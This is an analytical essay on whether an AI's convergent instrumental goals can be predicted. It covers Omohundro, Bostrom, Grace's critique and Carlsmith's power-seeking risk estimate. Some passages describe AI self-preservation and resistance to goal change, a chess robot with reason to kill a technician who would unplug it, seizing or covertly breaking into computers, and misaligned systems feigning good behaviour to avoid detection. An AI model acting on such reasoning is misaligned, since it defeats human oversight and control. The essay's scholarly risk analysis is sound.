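# Can an AI's convergent instrumental goals be identified in advance?

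## What convergent instrumental goals are, and why people try to predict them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is something an agent wants because it helps with a further goal. Writers on artificial intelligence call an instrumental goal convergent if it seems to serve a wide range of final goals across many situations. The usual candidates include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and gathering resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard form. People try to identify these goals because doing so might let them predict part of what an advanced AI will do without knowing its final goals. Others dispute that this is possible, and Katja Grace argued in 2014 that a list of useful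 subgoals falls short of a prediction.

### Goals and utilities

A woman might save money to buy a train ticket so that she can see her grandchildren. If she has no further purpose in seeing them, the visit is a final goal, and the money and the ticket are instrumental goals. The same thing can be both, as the University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values*, a philosophy teaching page, points out. For example, most people value survival for its own sake and also need to be alive to do anything else. Bostrom notes that an artificial agent might place no final value on its survival and still have an instrumental reason to survive.

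The standard AI example is a chess robot from a 2008 conference talk by Omohundro, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot's only final goal is to win chess games. Electricity, computing time and its own continued operation are useful to it only because they help it win.

Economists describe such an agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent wants more. Since an agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, it compares options by expected utility: the average utility of an option's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins this year, and its power supply is unreliable. With invented numbers, its two options might look like this:

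- Play at once. There is a 60% chance that the supply lasts and the robot wins 1,000 games, and a 40% chance that the supply fails early and it wins 100. The expected utility is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 100 = 640.
- Replace the supply first, which costs some playing time. There is now a 95% chance of 900 wins and a 5% chance of 100. The expected utility is 0.95 × 900 + 0.05 × 100 = 860.

The robot replaces the power supply only because doing so leads to more chess. Its utility function contains no term for power supplies. The choice also depends on how reliable the old supply is. If it already had a 95% chance of lasting, playing at once would be worth 955 and the robot would not replace it.

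Omohundro bases his expectation that an advanced AI would behave this way on a theorem from the foundations of microeconomics. As he describes it, an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility or else be open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources for nothing, even by its own standards. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who can therefore drive in circles for ever, burning fuel and never ending up better off. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such flaws when doing so took few resources.

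### If final goals can be anything

A chess robot's goal is to win at chess because somebody chose that goal for it. Bostrom argues that almost any other goal could be chosen, since more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any end. A superb planner's only final goal could in principle be to count the grains of sand on a particular island, or to calculate the decimals of pi.

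Bostrom qualifies the thesis by noting that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which agents are possible, not how hard it would be for engineers to give an agent a chosen goal. Bostrom can also accept that some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully understood them, because an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack the ability to understand them.

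The thesis implies that an artificial agent may be hard to predict. People predict one another largely by assuming that others also want food, safety and company. Even an alien would presumably be a product of evolution, so people could guess that it cares about injury or its offspring. An artificial agent need not care about any of these things. The more powerful the agent, the more its designers need to know in advance what it will do.

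Bostrom sees at least three ways to predict an agent's behaviour anyway. If the designers can give the agent a stable goal, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. If they copy the agent from a human brain, it may inherit that human's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. If neither applies, one can look for what an agent would have reason to do under almost any final goal. This approach requires the least knowledge of the particular agent. He expects it to work better as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it achieve its goals.

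### Guessing at means without knowing ends

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), gives an example that makes this kind of inference look natural. A traveller lands on a distant planet and finds a vast structure of metal pipes, crossed by superconducting cables that carry high-voltage current. She doesn't know whether the builders were making cars, computers, or something she has never heard of, but she would still conclude that somebody built the structure for a purpose.

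She would reason roughly that efficient manufacturing often means mining materials in one place and moving them to another, and that pipes are good for moving them. The best size and position for a pipe stay much the same over time, so a hard material like metal makes sense. Many kinds of operations need energy, and a superconducting cable looks like an efficient way to carry it. She could reason this way without knowing what the builders ultimately wanted.

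The traveller infers from the means she sees that some end exists. People who worry about AI want to reason in the other direction, predicting the means an agent will probably use from the fact that it will have some end. Arbital compares an agent that makes diamonds with one that makes paperclips. The finished products may not share a single chemical element, but the best ways to transport energy to the two factories are probably very similar.

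Arbital also turns this into a rough definition. A class X of the policies an agent could follow is a convergent strategy if, for most utility functions *U* that can be stated compactly, the policy π with the highest expected utility E[*U* | π] belongs to X. To define "most", the article suggests taking every computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as a workable utility function, and setting an admittedly arbitrary threshold of 90%. It does not attempt the count, but judges intuitively that the best policy belongs to X for at least that share of the programs.

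Bostrom's own definition, which he calls the instrumental convergence thesis, is less formal. He holds that we can identify several instrumental values that, if attained, would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values.

A convergent subgoal has to be useful for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and meeting one condition doesn't guarantee meeting the other. A life jacket helps a drowning person whatever her other goals are, but it is of little use on dry land. A book of chess openings is useful nearly anywhere, but only to someone who cares about chess. Bostrom's example of a convergent subgoal in human life is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to do it for its own sake, but for people in contemporary societies it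 prevents trouble that would interfere with many other plans.

### The two lists

Omohundro first posted his paper in late 2007, and it appeared in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008. He called the items on his list "drives", meaning tendencies that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom proposed five categories in 2012 and kept them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

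| What the agent would seek | Why it would help | Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | An agent that is still around can go on working for its goal | Self-protection | Self-preservation |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self with different goals would work for those instead | Protecting the utility function | Goal-content integrity |
| Thinking better | Better decisions make success more likely | Self-improvement, rational economic behaviour | Cognitive enhancement |
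| Better methods and tools | The same inputs yield more of what the agent wants | Efficient use of resources | Technological perfection |
| More matter, energy, space and time | Nearly any project can use them | Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition |
| Making its goals explicit | Later versions of the agent must know what to aim for | Clarifying goals as a utility function | No entry |
| An accurate measure of success | A false reading wins no games | Protecting utility measurement from corruption | No entry |

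Keeping one's final goals is listed as a convergent instrumental goal because an agent judges a proposed change by the goals it has now. This tends to puzzle people, since humans change their minds about what matters and often feel better for it. Suppose someone wants to alter the chess robot so that it also values checkers. Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that the robot would resist, because the altered robot would play less chess. The argument covers only final goals, and an intelligent agent will constantly drop and replace its subgoals as it learns more.

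Two entries appear only on Omohundro's list, and both come from his interest in systems that rewrite their own code. The first concerns a system working out its own goals, which its designers may have buried in a complicated algorithm. Until it does, it cannot reliably pass those goals on to its later versions. The second concerns how a system measures its success. A chess robot might keep its count of wins in an internal register. If its utility is the number in that register, the easiest way to do well is to increase the number without playing chess. In his talk, Omohundro compared this to the laboratory rats that refused food in order to keep pressing a button wired to their pleasure centres. A robot whose utility depends on games it has really won gains nothing by changing the register.

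Omohundro and Bostrom disagree somewhat about rationality. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to eliminate their irrationalities and approach the economist's ideal agent. Bostrom agrees that better thinking is usually worth having, but he doesn't believe the threat of exploitation gives every agent a strong reason to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by being slightly incoherent and saves some effort.

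They also write about different agents. Omohundro's claim covers sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. Bostrom writes mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence, which would reason far better than any human, and some of his boldest predictions concern one with no serious rivals. He expects that an extremely wide range of final goals would give such an agent reason to send self-replicating probes into space and keep acquiring resources without limit. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use material from elsewhere to build defences, or computers to plan how best to use what it has at home.

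The number of entries on either list has little significance. By 2013 Omohundro had regrouped his drives under four headings (self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement) and treated making copies of oneself as a form of self-protection. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) lists copying separately. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* records an earlier list of his, from 2007, in which creativity was one of four drives.

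### What the thesis claims about an agent

The word "drive" can mislead. Bostrom avoids it because it suggests an urge that willpower might sometimes resist, and people file tax returns without feeling that sort of urge. Arbital makes the same point with air travel. Nearly everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket, but it would be wrong to infer that passengers enjoy buying tickets, since they bought them to get somewhere.

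The thesis requires an agent that chooses its actions by their expected consequences and understands enough about itself and the world to see which actions would help. Nobody has to build in a desire for survival or resources. An agent that doesn't know it is a program running on a computer won't see why it should acquire more computing power. Arbital allows that an agent could also come to seek computing power without this understanding, if programmers add computing power, the system does better, and training then reinforces whatever behaviour led to the extra power. A separate desire for resources could even work against the agent's goal, since a paperclip maker that also wanted to hoard steel might keep steel it should be turning into paperclips.

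This is why Omohundro and Bostrom worry about goals that sound harmless. The chess robot is not hostile to anyone, but its utility function, as Omohundro observes, gives no negative weight to murder. If it believes that a technician will keep trying to unplug it, it therefore has a reason to kill the technician. Bostrom draws a similar conclusion about an agent that only wants to calculate pi, because humans might threaten it and are made of matter it could use.

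The thesis predicts the kinds of thing an agent will pursue. Bostrom says it does not make the agent's particular actions easy to predict, since a superintelligence could find ways to protect itself or gather resources that no human has thought of. Similarly, anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, but a spectator who could predict each of its moves would have to play as well as the program. Neither author claims that the subgoals are universal. Omohundro mentions "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, to which his reasoning does not apply, and Bostrom attaches exceptions or conditions to all five of his categories.

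## Why a list of useful subgoals is not yet a prediction

Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists cannot predict what an AI will do without further argument. Katja Grace made this case in November 2014, while leading a weekly online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She said she knew of no strong criticism of the instrumental convergence thesis, so she would play devil's advocate. Her case is only a few paragraphs long, and philosophers have since made several of the same points in more detail.

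### Grace's argument

Grace does not dispute that some subgoals serve many ends. She doubts that this is enough to predict anything, because a useful forecast depends on a series of claims, each of which goes beyond the one before:

1. Some subgoals are useful for many different final goals.
2. We can identify at least some of those subgoals in advance.
3. AI systems will give these subgoals priority over other things they could do.
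4. This will hold for the kinds of AI that people actually build, in a substantial range of the situations those systems actually face.

Bostrom has already named five useful subgoals, but knowing that an agent would be better off with more resources doesn't tell us how hard it will try to get them. People who worry about AI want to conclude that it will compete hard with humans for resources, or go to great lengths to stay switched on. Claims 1 and 2 are consistent with a harmless AI that would accept free computing power but never go out of its way to get any.

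To know what an agent will prioritize, we have to know what else it could do, and Grace thinks we can be much less confident that we have thought of all the alternatives. Intelligence seems useful for nearly everything, for example, yet adults devote little effort to increasing their own, because other uses of their time are usually more useful. A list can also easily leave things out, as her notes on Bostrom's chapter suggest. Trade and social influence help people with all kinds of plans, but neither has its own entry in his list. She guesses that Bostrom was picturing a single AI more powerful than the rest of the world combined, which would have little use for status or trading partners. An AI in roughly a human's position would find them as useful as a human does.

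Her doubt about alternatives applies more strongly to some subgoals than others. A student who wants to be a surgeon has to go to medical school, so we can predict that she will try to, without listing every other way she might spend those years. Staying in existence is somewhat similarly necessary for a chess robot that has to play its own games, but becoming more intelligent isn't, since the robot could win plenty of games as it is.

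Grace also objects that nobody had said how general or how strong these subgoals were likely to be, or how to weight the possible goals an AI might have. The weights can change the forecast a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ninety of a hundred possible final goals would lead an agent to hoard resources. Someone who weights every goal equally will expect hoarding nine times out of ten. But if developers only ever produce five of the hundred, all equally often, and only one of those five leads to hoarding, the right figure is one in five. Two forecasters could therefore agree about which goals favour hoarding and still disagree about how likely it is. Grace adds that, without any quantities, the discussion may not have been concrete enough to address what is likely in practice.

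Her remaining doubt is about which agents and situations people have in mind. The case for convergent subgoals comes from theoretical reasoning about what we consider default rational agents in normal circumstances, and engineers may build something quite different. Even if nearly every conceivable set of values would favour gathering resources ruthlessly, Grace says it wouldn't be very surprising if an AI that somehow got its values, imperfectly, from humans cared about acquiring things only by certain means, or generally disliked greed.

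She concludes that it is unclear whether we can identify important convergent subgoals, and therefore unclear how much they help to predict the behaviour of real AI systems. She neither argues that AI systems will leave resources alone nor offers a rival forecast. The research projects she suggested to the group include finding a more quantitative account of how strong or prevalent these subgoals are, and working out which ones would be convergent among just the AI systems that people are likely to develop.

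### Useful to have, or likely to be pursued

Bostrom's statement of the thesis moves from what would help an agent to what many agents will probably pursue. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats these as separate claims and adds a stronger one, which he thinks the usual argument for catastrophe requires:

- **Goal Realization.** Several things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
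- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if the agents succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal Realization is about individual goals, whereas Goal Pursuit is about agents, who usually have several goals at once. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he might occasionally compromise these values, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a great deal of money.

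Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* similarly distinguishes the claim that power, technology and resources would be valuable to a superintelligent agent from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one. He values the time it would take more than the money, and he would probably worry about failing too. To predict what will happen once a superintelligent agent exists, we need to know how it will behave, and a list of things it would benefit from having doesn't settle that.

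The two examples show different reasons not to pursue a useful subgoal. Gallow would have to give up too much in the attempt, while Thorstad stipulates that he would get away with the robbery but is held back by his other values. Omohundro's chess robot has only one final goal, so it has no other values to hold it back, but it might still decline to pursue a fortune if it had to give up too many games to do so. A household robot with many values might be able to get a fortune very easily and still refuse to steal it. Anyone who predicts that an AI will seek resources has to rule out both reasons for restraint.

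What Gallow calls rational to pursue also differs slightly from what Thorstad calls likely to be pursued. An agent may miss a good plan, or may seek power when doing so is a mistake. The difference hardly matters for a near-perfect planner, but it could matter a lot for an AI that plans well in some situations and badly in others.

People confuse these claims partly because the same words can express both. Saying that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources could mean that resources would be useful to it, or that it would be rational for it to pursue them. Gallow calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends a modest claim when challenged and then goes back to relying on a bolder one.

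Several recent definitions also state only versions of the modest claim, Goal Realization. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, defines instrumental convergence as the claim that certain subgoals are useful for achieving a wide variety of final goals. Thorstad quotes similar definitions from the philosopher Leonard Dung and from a joint paper by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. These works go on to discuss what AI systems will do. Bales and colleagues, for instance, say immediately after their definition that, given the thesis, we might expect sufficiently advanced goal-directed systems to pursue such subgoals. But the name "instrumental convergence" has already been given to the easier claim that the subgoals are useful, so a reader may not notice that the prediction about behavior needs its own argument.

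Christian Tarsney (2025) is more careful in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He introduces the idea informally in terms of usefulness, but his precise definition requires that most final goals make it rational to pursue the subgoal, which depends on the agent's other options. This definition still leaves open whether the goals of real AI systems resemble most possible goals. Bales and colleagues raise this problem themselves, following the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, noting that the thesis could be true and yet irrelevant if the subgoals wouldn't help with the goals that future systems actually have.

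Showing that a subgoal is useful takes different evidence from showing that an agent will pursue it. A survey might find that 95% of people could do more of what they want with an extra million dollars. That would be good evidence for a human version of Goal Realization, but very little evidence about how many people are planning robberies. To estimate that, we would need to know about things like their other options, their consciences and the police.

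Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim still, because it concerns how far agents will go. Most people, including Thorstad, hope to be paid every month, but far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anybody seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because most people find ruling the world rather unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

His examples show that an agent can find something useful without pursuing it, or pursue it without wanting an unlimited amount of it. They don't show that an artificial agent will have a human's restraint. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it might have none, but anyone who predicts catastrophe still has to give a reason to expect engineers to build an agent like that.

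### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), shows most clearly how much convergence an argument needs. Carlsmith asks whether misaligned AI will, by 2070, cause an existential catastrophe, loosely an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He calls an AI's behaviour misaligned if its designers did not intend it and it comes from problems with the system's objectives.

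He focuses on what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that model represents reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

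The table gives the six steps under Thorstad's labels. Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier steps are true. The last column marks how strong a version of convergence each step seems to need.

| Step | Claim | Probability | Convergence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | None |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | None |
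| Alignment Difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Goal Pursuit, for systems that developers could build and situations those systems would meet |
| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Goal Pursuit by some deployed systems, strong enough to do great harm |
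| Disempowerment | This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, by one system or by many together |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None beyond the previous step |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

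Possibility and Incentives are about what people can build and will want to build. Carlsmith gives Incentives 80%, mainly because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for many tasks. He leaves 20% for the chance that collections of specialised, non-APS systems can do the same work. Neither Possibility nor Incentives depends on convergence, although convergence would apply to far fewer systems if they failed.

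The difference between what would be useful to a system and what it would pursue first matters for Alignment Difficulty. As Thorstad reads the argument, alignment is difficult because it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. Goal Realization is a natural starting point for this argument, but it is not sufficient. Carlsmith himself describes a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, plans strategically to send electricity only to town A, when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. More computers might help it do this, but it could still be a system that never considers plans involving hacking into computers or resisting shutdown. Carlsmith thinks training might produce such habits, though he suspects it would be "a delicate dance" to get a system to ignore plans that it is in a position to see would work.

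For this reason Carlsmith presents his version of instrumental convergence as an empirical claim. He claims that if an APS system is misaligned, and some of its misaligned behaviour involves strategic planning for problematic objectives, then by default we should expect it to be less than fully aligned with respect to power. This is weaker than it may sound, because he counts a system as fully aligned in this respect only if no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in a misaligned way. He counts some extraordinary situations as physically possible, including one in which a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a bolt of lightning all hit the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond. He calls a system practically aligned if it doesn't seek power in a misaligned way on any input it will in fact receive.

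If Carlsmith's convergence claim is true, there is probably some possible situation in which the system would seek power. Alignment Difficulty concerns the situations the system would actually meet after deployment, which is the condition Grace insisted on. Getting from one to the other requires knowing the system's capabilities and surroundings, and how well its operators can control them. Carlsmith says he finds practical alignment much harder to think about than full alignment, which is partly why he gives the step only 40%.

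He also wants to predict that a system will by default seek power in circumstances where it would be planning for problematic objectives, where seeking power would promote those objectives, and where its model of the world lets it recognise this. He calls this part of the argument one of his top candidates for where the abstractions might mislead. A system might plan only in a weak sense that doesn't support the prediction, and it is easy to confuse that sense with the stronger one the prediction needs.

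Carlsmith says that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition. Gallow thinks that such a definition makes the claim true but uninteresting. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is worth having. But birthday candles are also worth having if getting them requires giving nothing up, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will collect them. We also wouldn't know what power in this sense looked like for an agent whose ends we didn't know, or whether the agent's having more of it would leave humans with less. Carlsmith adds that particular things, such as money, computing power and infrastructure, are useful for a very wide variety of objectives. This claim is empirical, so it isn't empty in the way Gallow describes, but it is still a form of Goal Realization.

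Carlsmith comes closer to Goal Pursuit when he considers the objection that many people don't seem very hungry for power. He says most people would not devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He and Gallow therefore agree about the would-be billionaire. Carlsmith expects an agent to seek power when it has the ability and opportunity to do so with little sacrifice. If so, the forecast depends on how often AI systems will have such easy opportunities.

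The Power-Seeking step requires less than Goal Pursuit in one way and more in another. It requires less because only *some* deployed systems have to seek power, while Thorstad's definition covers a wide range of intelligent agents. If one system in a thousand tended to seek power and developers deployed ten thousand independently trained systems, we should expect about ten of them to have that tendency. But we would then need another reason to expect it in even one system per thousand, because the convergence argument was supposed to justify that expectation by showing that the tendency is common.

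Predicting catastrophe takes more than a list of useful subgoals, because the systems would have to do an enormous amount of harm. Thorstad argues that showing an AI will be misaligned is not enough to establish this. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, since its designers didn't want that goal, but it wouldn't threaten anybody. He suggests two ways misalignment could be serious enough. In catastrophic underweighting, a system assigns far too little disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment. In rapid swamping, a system values some other goal so strongly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity.

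Carlsmith gives Disempowerment only a 40% probability, even assuming the trillion dollars of damage in the previous step. That is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and he thinks there is a very large difference between that and the loss of all human control. People might contain the systems responsible, pass laws or recall products. Thorstad holds that the argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit to get this far, and compares it to an individual who wants to rule the world. The comparison works best for a single dominant AI. Carlsmith's step is about power-seeking in aggregate, and he notes that when no one AI is dominant, not every instance has to be catastrophic on its own. On this reading, many systems could together disempower people without any of them seeking world domination, just as a large enough fishing fleet can empty the sea without any boat intending to. But the efforts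 of many systems would have to add up, and showing that they would requires an argument about how the systems would interact with each other and with people, which a list of convergent subgoals doesn't contain.

Other writers also separate these steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats the claim that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power separately from the claim that this will permanently disempower humanity. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* describes what would make a takeover attempt rational for an AI. The AI must be able to plan in pursuit of goals, its motives must have the right structure, and its overall incentives must favour takeover. An AI stands to gain from the attempt, all things considered, only if it meets the last condition, and Goal Realization alone doesn't establish that it does.

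None of this shows that Carlsmith's 5% estimate is too high. His 40% for Alignment Difficulty already reflects considerable doubt about whether practical alignment will be hard. If a more sceptical reader cut it to 10% and left everything else alone, the result would be about 1.3%. Many people would consider a 1.3% chance of permanently losing control of the future an emergency, though the sceptic could reply that nobody has good grounds for that figure either.

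### What a warning needs

Carlsmith's report, read as a forecast, implies that an existential catastrophe of this kind probably won't happen by 2070. His first estimate put the probability at roughly 5%. He does not claim to be forecasting in the strict sense, because he thinks his premises are too imprecise for something like a prediction market. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He still calls the risk disturbingly substantive, which is consistent with these estimates because even an unlikely catastrophe can be worth guarding against.

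Perhaps nobody can predict that advanced AI systems will give priority to gathering power. The best reply to Grace is that a developer deciding whether to release such a system needs to know whether it is safe to assume that it won't. Bales and colleagues likewise advise readers to treat the arguments for catastrophic risk as attempts to show that it is plausible, rather than to prove it or show that it is very likely.

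Tarsney argues that if agents with most possible final goals tend by default to pursue power, it is hard to be very confident, before deploying a new agent for the first time, that training has removed this tendency. He also assumes the orthogonality thesis, which means that an agent's intelligence is no reassurance about its goals. He further assumes that alignment is difficult, or at least that developers will find it difficult to be sure they have succeeded before the agent can act in the real world. To conclude that there is a catastrophic risk, one must also assume that an agent with superhuman capabilities that valued power as a means would be extremely dangerous. It might disempower humanity, use its power to achieve a terrible final goal, or harm people to remove a threat.

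Arguing against deploying a system can require much less evidence than predicting that it will seek power. Suppose, for illustration, that an uncontrolled bid for power would do 1,000 times as much harm as deployment would do good. Deployment is then a bad bet if the chance of such a bid is greater than one in a thousand. Someone forecasting the bid would have to show that it was more likely than not, while someone opposing deployment would only have to show that the developer could not reasonably be 99.9% confident of avoiding it.

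The bar is this low only because the harm is so large, so the argument has to be about power-seeking that would do that much harm, and it needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit again. Even if we can't be 99.9% sure that an agent will never take more computing time than it should, we might still be 99.9% sure that it won't try to overthrow humanity. Similarly, Thorstad's colleagues are presumably much more confident that he won't seek world domination than that he won't ask for a raise. It is therefore a mistake to combine the probability that an agent will seek *some* power with the harm that would result if humanity lost *all* of its power.

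The reply also depends on some version of convergence being true. Nobody can prove before deployment that an AI has no hidden arbitrary goal, such as painting the Moon green, and nobody delays a release for that reason. Power differs because there is supposed to be a reason to expect agents to want it even when nobody gave them that goal. Without that reason, the developer would face only ordinary uncertainty about a new machine. Even a fairly weak reason can justify concern, as long as it makes power-seeking appreciably more likely than a randomly chosen harmful behavior.

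Tarsney uses "default" to mean a tendency among agents with most *possible* final goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. Most possible arrangements of the letters in a newspaper are gibberish, but readers rightly expect sentences because writers and editors are good at producing them. How much the default matters therefore depends on how reliably developers can give an AI the goals they want, and we can't infer that from convergence. Tarsney says it is currently unclear whether reliably removing undesirable tendencies will be hard, and he isn't sure how much weight he ultimately gives to the whole argument for catastrophic risk. He aims only to partially vindicate one of its premises. He was writing partly in response to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper.

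His claim is about confidence before deployment, and evidence will accumulate afterwards. If thousands of capable agents worked for years without trying to gain power, we could reasonably worry less. How much less depends on whether their good behaviour could be a strategy. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term objectives might keep behaving well long after deployment because seeking power openly was not yet worth the risk of detection. A clean record would be weak evidence about such a system, and much better evidence about one that couldn't plan so far ahead or couldn't tell when people were watching.

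People who accept all of this can still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad notes that existential risk from AI has drawn unprecedented international concern, including a summit convened by the British prime minister in 2023, and he thinks such concern should rest on a correspondingly strong argument. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes nearly the opposite complaint about Carlsmith. Carlsmith asks how we might fail to avoid a catastrophe, instead of how we might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely, and the reviewer thinks this may bias everyone towards risk estimates that are too low.

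How much proof to ask for probably depends on the proposed action. Testing a new system for attempts to copy itself or acquire unauthorised computing power takes relatively few resources, so a plausible story about why it might do so is enough to justify the test. Giving up the benefits of a whole class of AI systems for decades would be a great sacrifice, and justifying it would require at least a rough idea of how likely the behaviour is and how far it would go, which depends on the quantities that Grace found missing.

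## Comparing a subgoal with the alternatives

The opportunity cost of pursuing a subgoal is the best other use the agent could have made of the same time and resources. A subgoal can be useful to almost every agent and still be less useful than that alternative, so a forecaster has to know what the alternatives are. Grace doubts that anyone has thought of them all.

### How one missing option changes a forecast

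Suppose an AI wants only to finish a project and has a 0.60 chance of success if it starts at once. Extra computers would raise this to 0.80, but the AI would have to seize them, and the attempt would ruin the project with probability *q*, perhaps because the owners would notice and switch the AI off. If the AI tries to seize the computers, its overall chance of success is (1 − *q*) × 0.80, which is greater than 0.60 only if *q* is below 0.25.

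If *q* is 0.10, seizing the computers gives a 0.72 chance of success, so a forecaster who knows of these two options will predict a seizure. But suppose she has overlooked a third option, which is to offer the owners something in return for the use of their computers. Bargaining takes a while, so the chance of success is 0.75 instead of 0.80, but there is no risk of ruin. Seizing the computers is now the best option only if (1 − *q*) × 0.80 is greater than 0.75. That requires *q* to be below 0.0625, so at 0.10 the AI will trade.

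| Risk of ruin, *q* | Start at once | Seize computers first | Trade for computers first | Best option if trade is overlooked | Best option overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.784 | 0.75 | Seize | Seize |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.75 | Seize | Trade |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 | Start at once | Trade |

The computers are equally useful in every row. At 0.10, the forecaster was also right that the AI would try to get more of them, but she was wrong about how, which is what the owners would have wanted to know. Bostrom's category of resource acquisition covers both robbery and trade, so a prediction that an AI will acquire resources can come true without anyone being worse off.

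Adding an option to the list can displace the top-ranked option but can't move another existing option into first place. A forecaster with an incomplete list will therefore tend to overrate the options she has thought of. She won't necessarily overrate the danger, because the missing option could be more dangerous. For example, if the AI could secretly break into the computers with only a 0.01 risk of ruin, its chance of success would be 0.792, and it would do that instead of trading.

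People can easily overlook this comparison when they discuss what an agent has reason to do. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin starts from the widely held view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. For example, someone who wants to stay dry has an instrumental reason to put up an umbrella, unless the umbrella is full of holes. On this view, Bostrom needs the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin examines two philosophical accounts of what "promotes" means and argues that neither supports this premise.

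One of these accounts is probabilistic. In the example above, with *q* at 0.10, seizing the computers makes success more likely than starting at once would, but less likely than trading would, so whether it promotes the project depends on which alternative we compare it with. Even if the AI has a reason to seize the computers, it may have a better reason to trade for them.

In Grace's example, adults usually put their effort into things other than raising their intelligence. We can't infer that an AI would make the same choice. Adults know of no way to become much cleverer, but an AI might be able to think faster by moving to a better computer, which could take only a few minutes. The example shows only that we need to know how much time and effort an improvement takes, as well as how useful it is.

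Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, so even a short delay may be too long. It doesn't need to develop advanced technology or hoard resources, and doing so would be irrational because you would wait longer for your milk. It might spend a few seconds checking the traffic if this saved a few minutes on the road. But it should stop planning once another second of thought would save less than a second of driving, which happens quickly for a trip to the grocery store.

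### When seizing power beats cooperating

Cooperation is the alternative to seizing power that matters most to humans. Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that how likely an AI is to be aggressive depends mainly on how much utility it expects from cooperating, compared with successful aggression and with failed aggression.

We can write this comparison as an inequality. Let *S* be the AI's utility if it attacks and wins, *F* its utility if it attacks and loses, *C* its expected utility if it cooperates, and *p* its chance of winning. Attacking is better when

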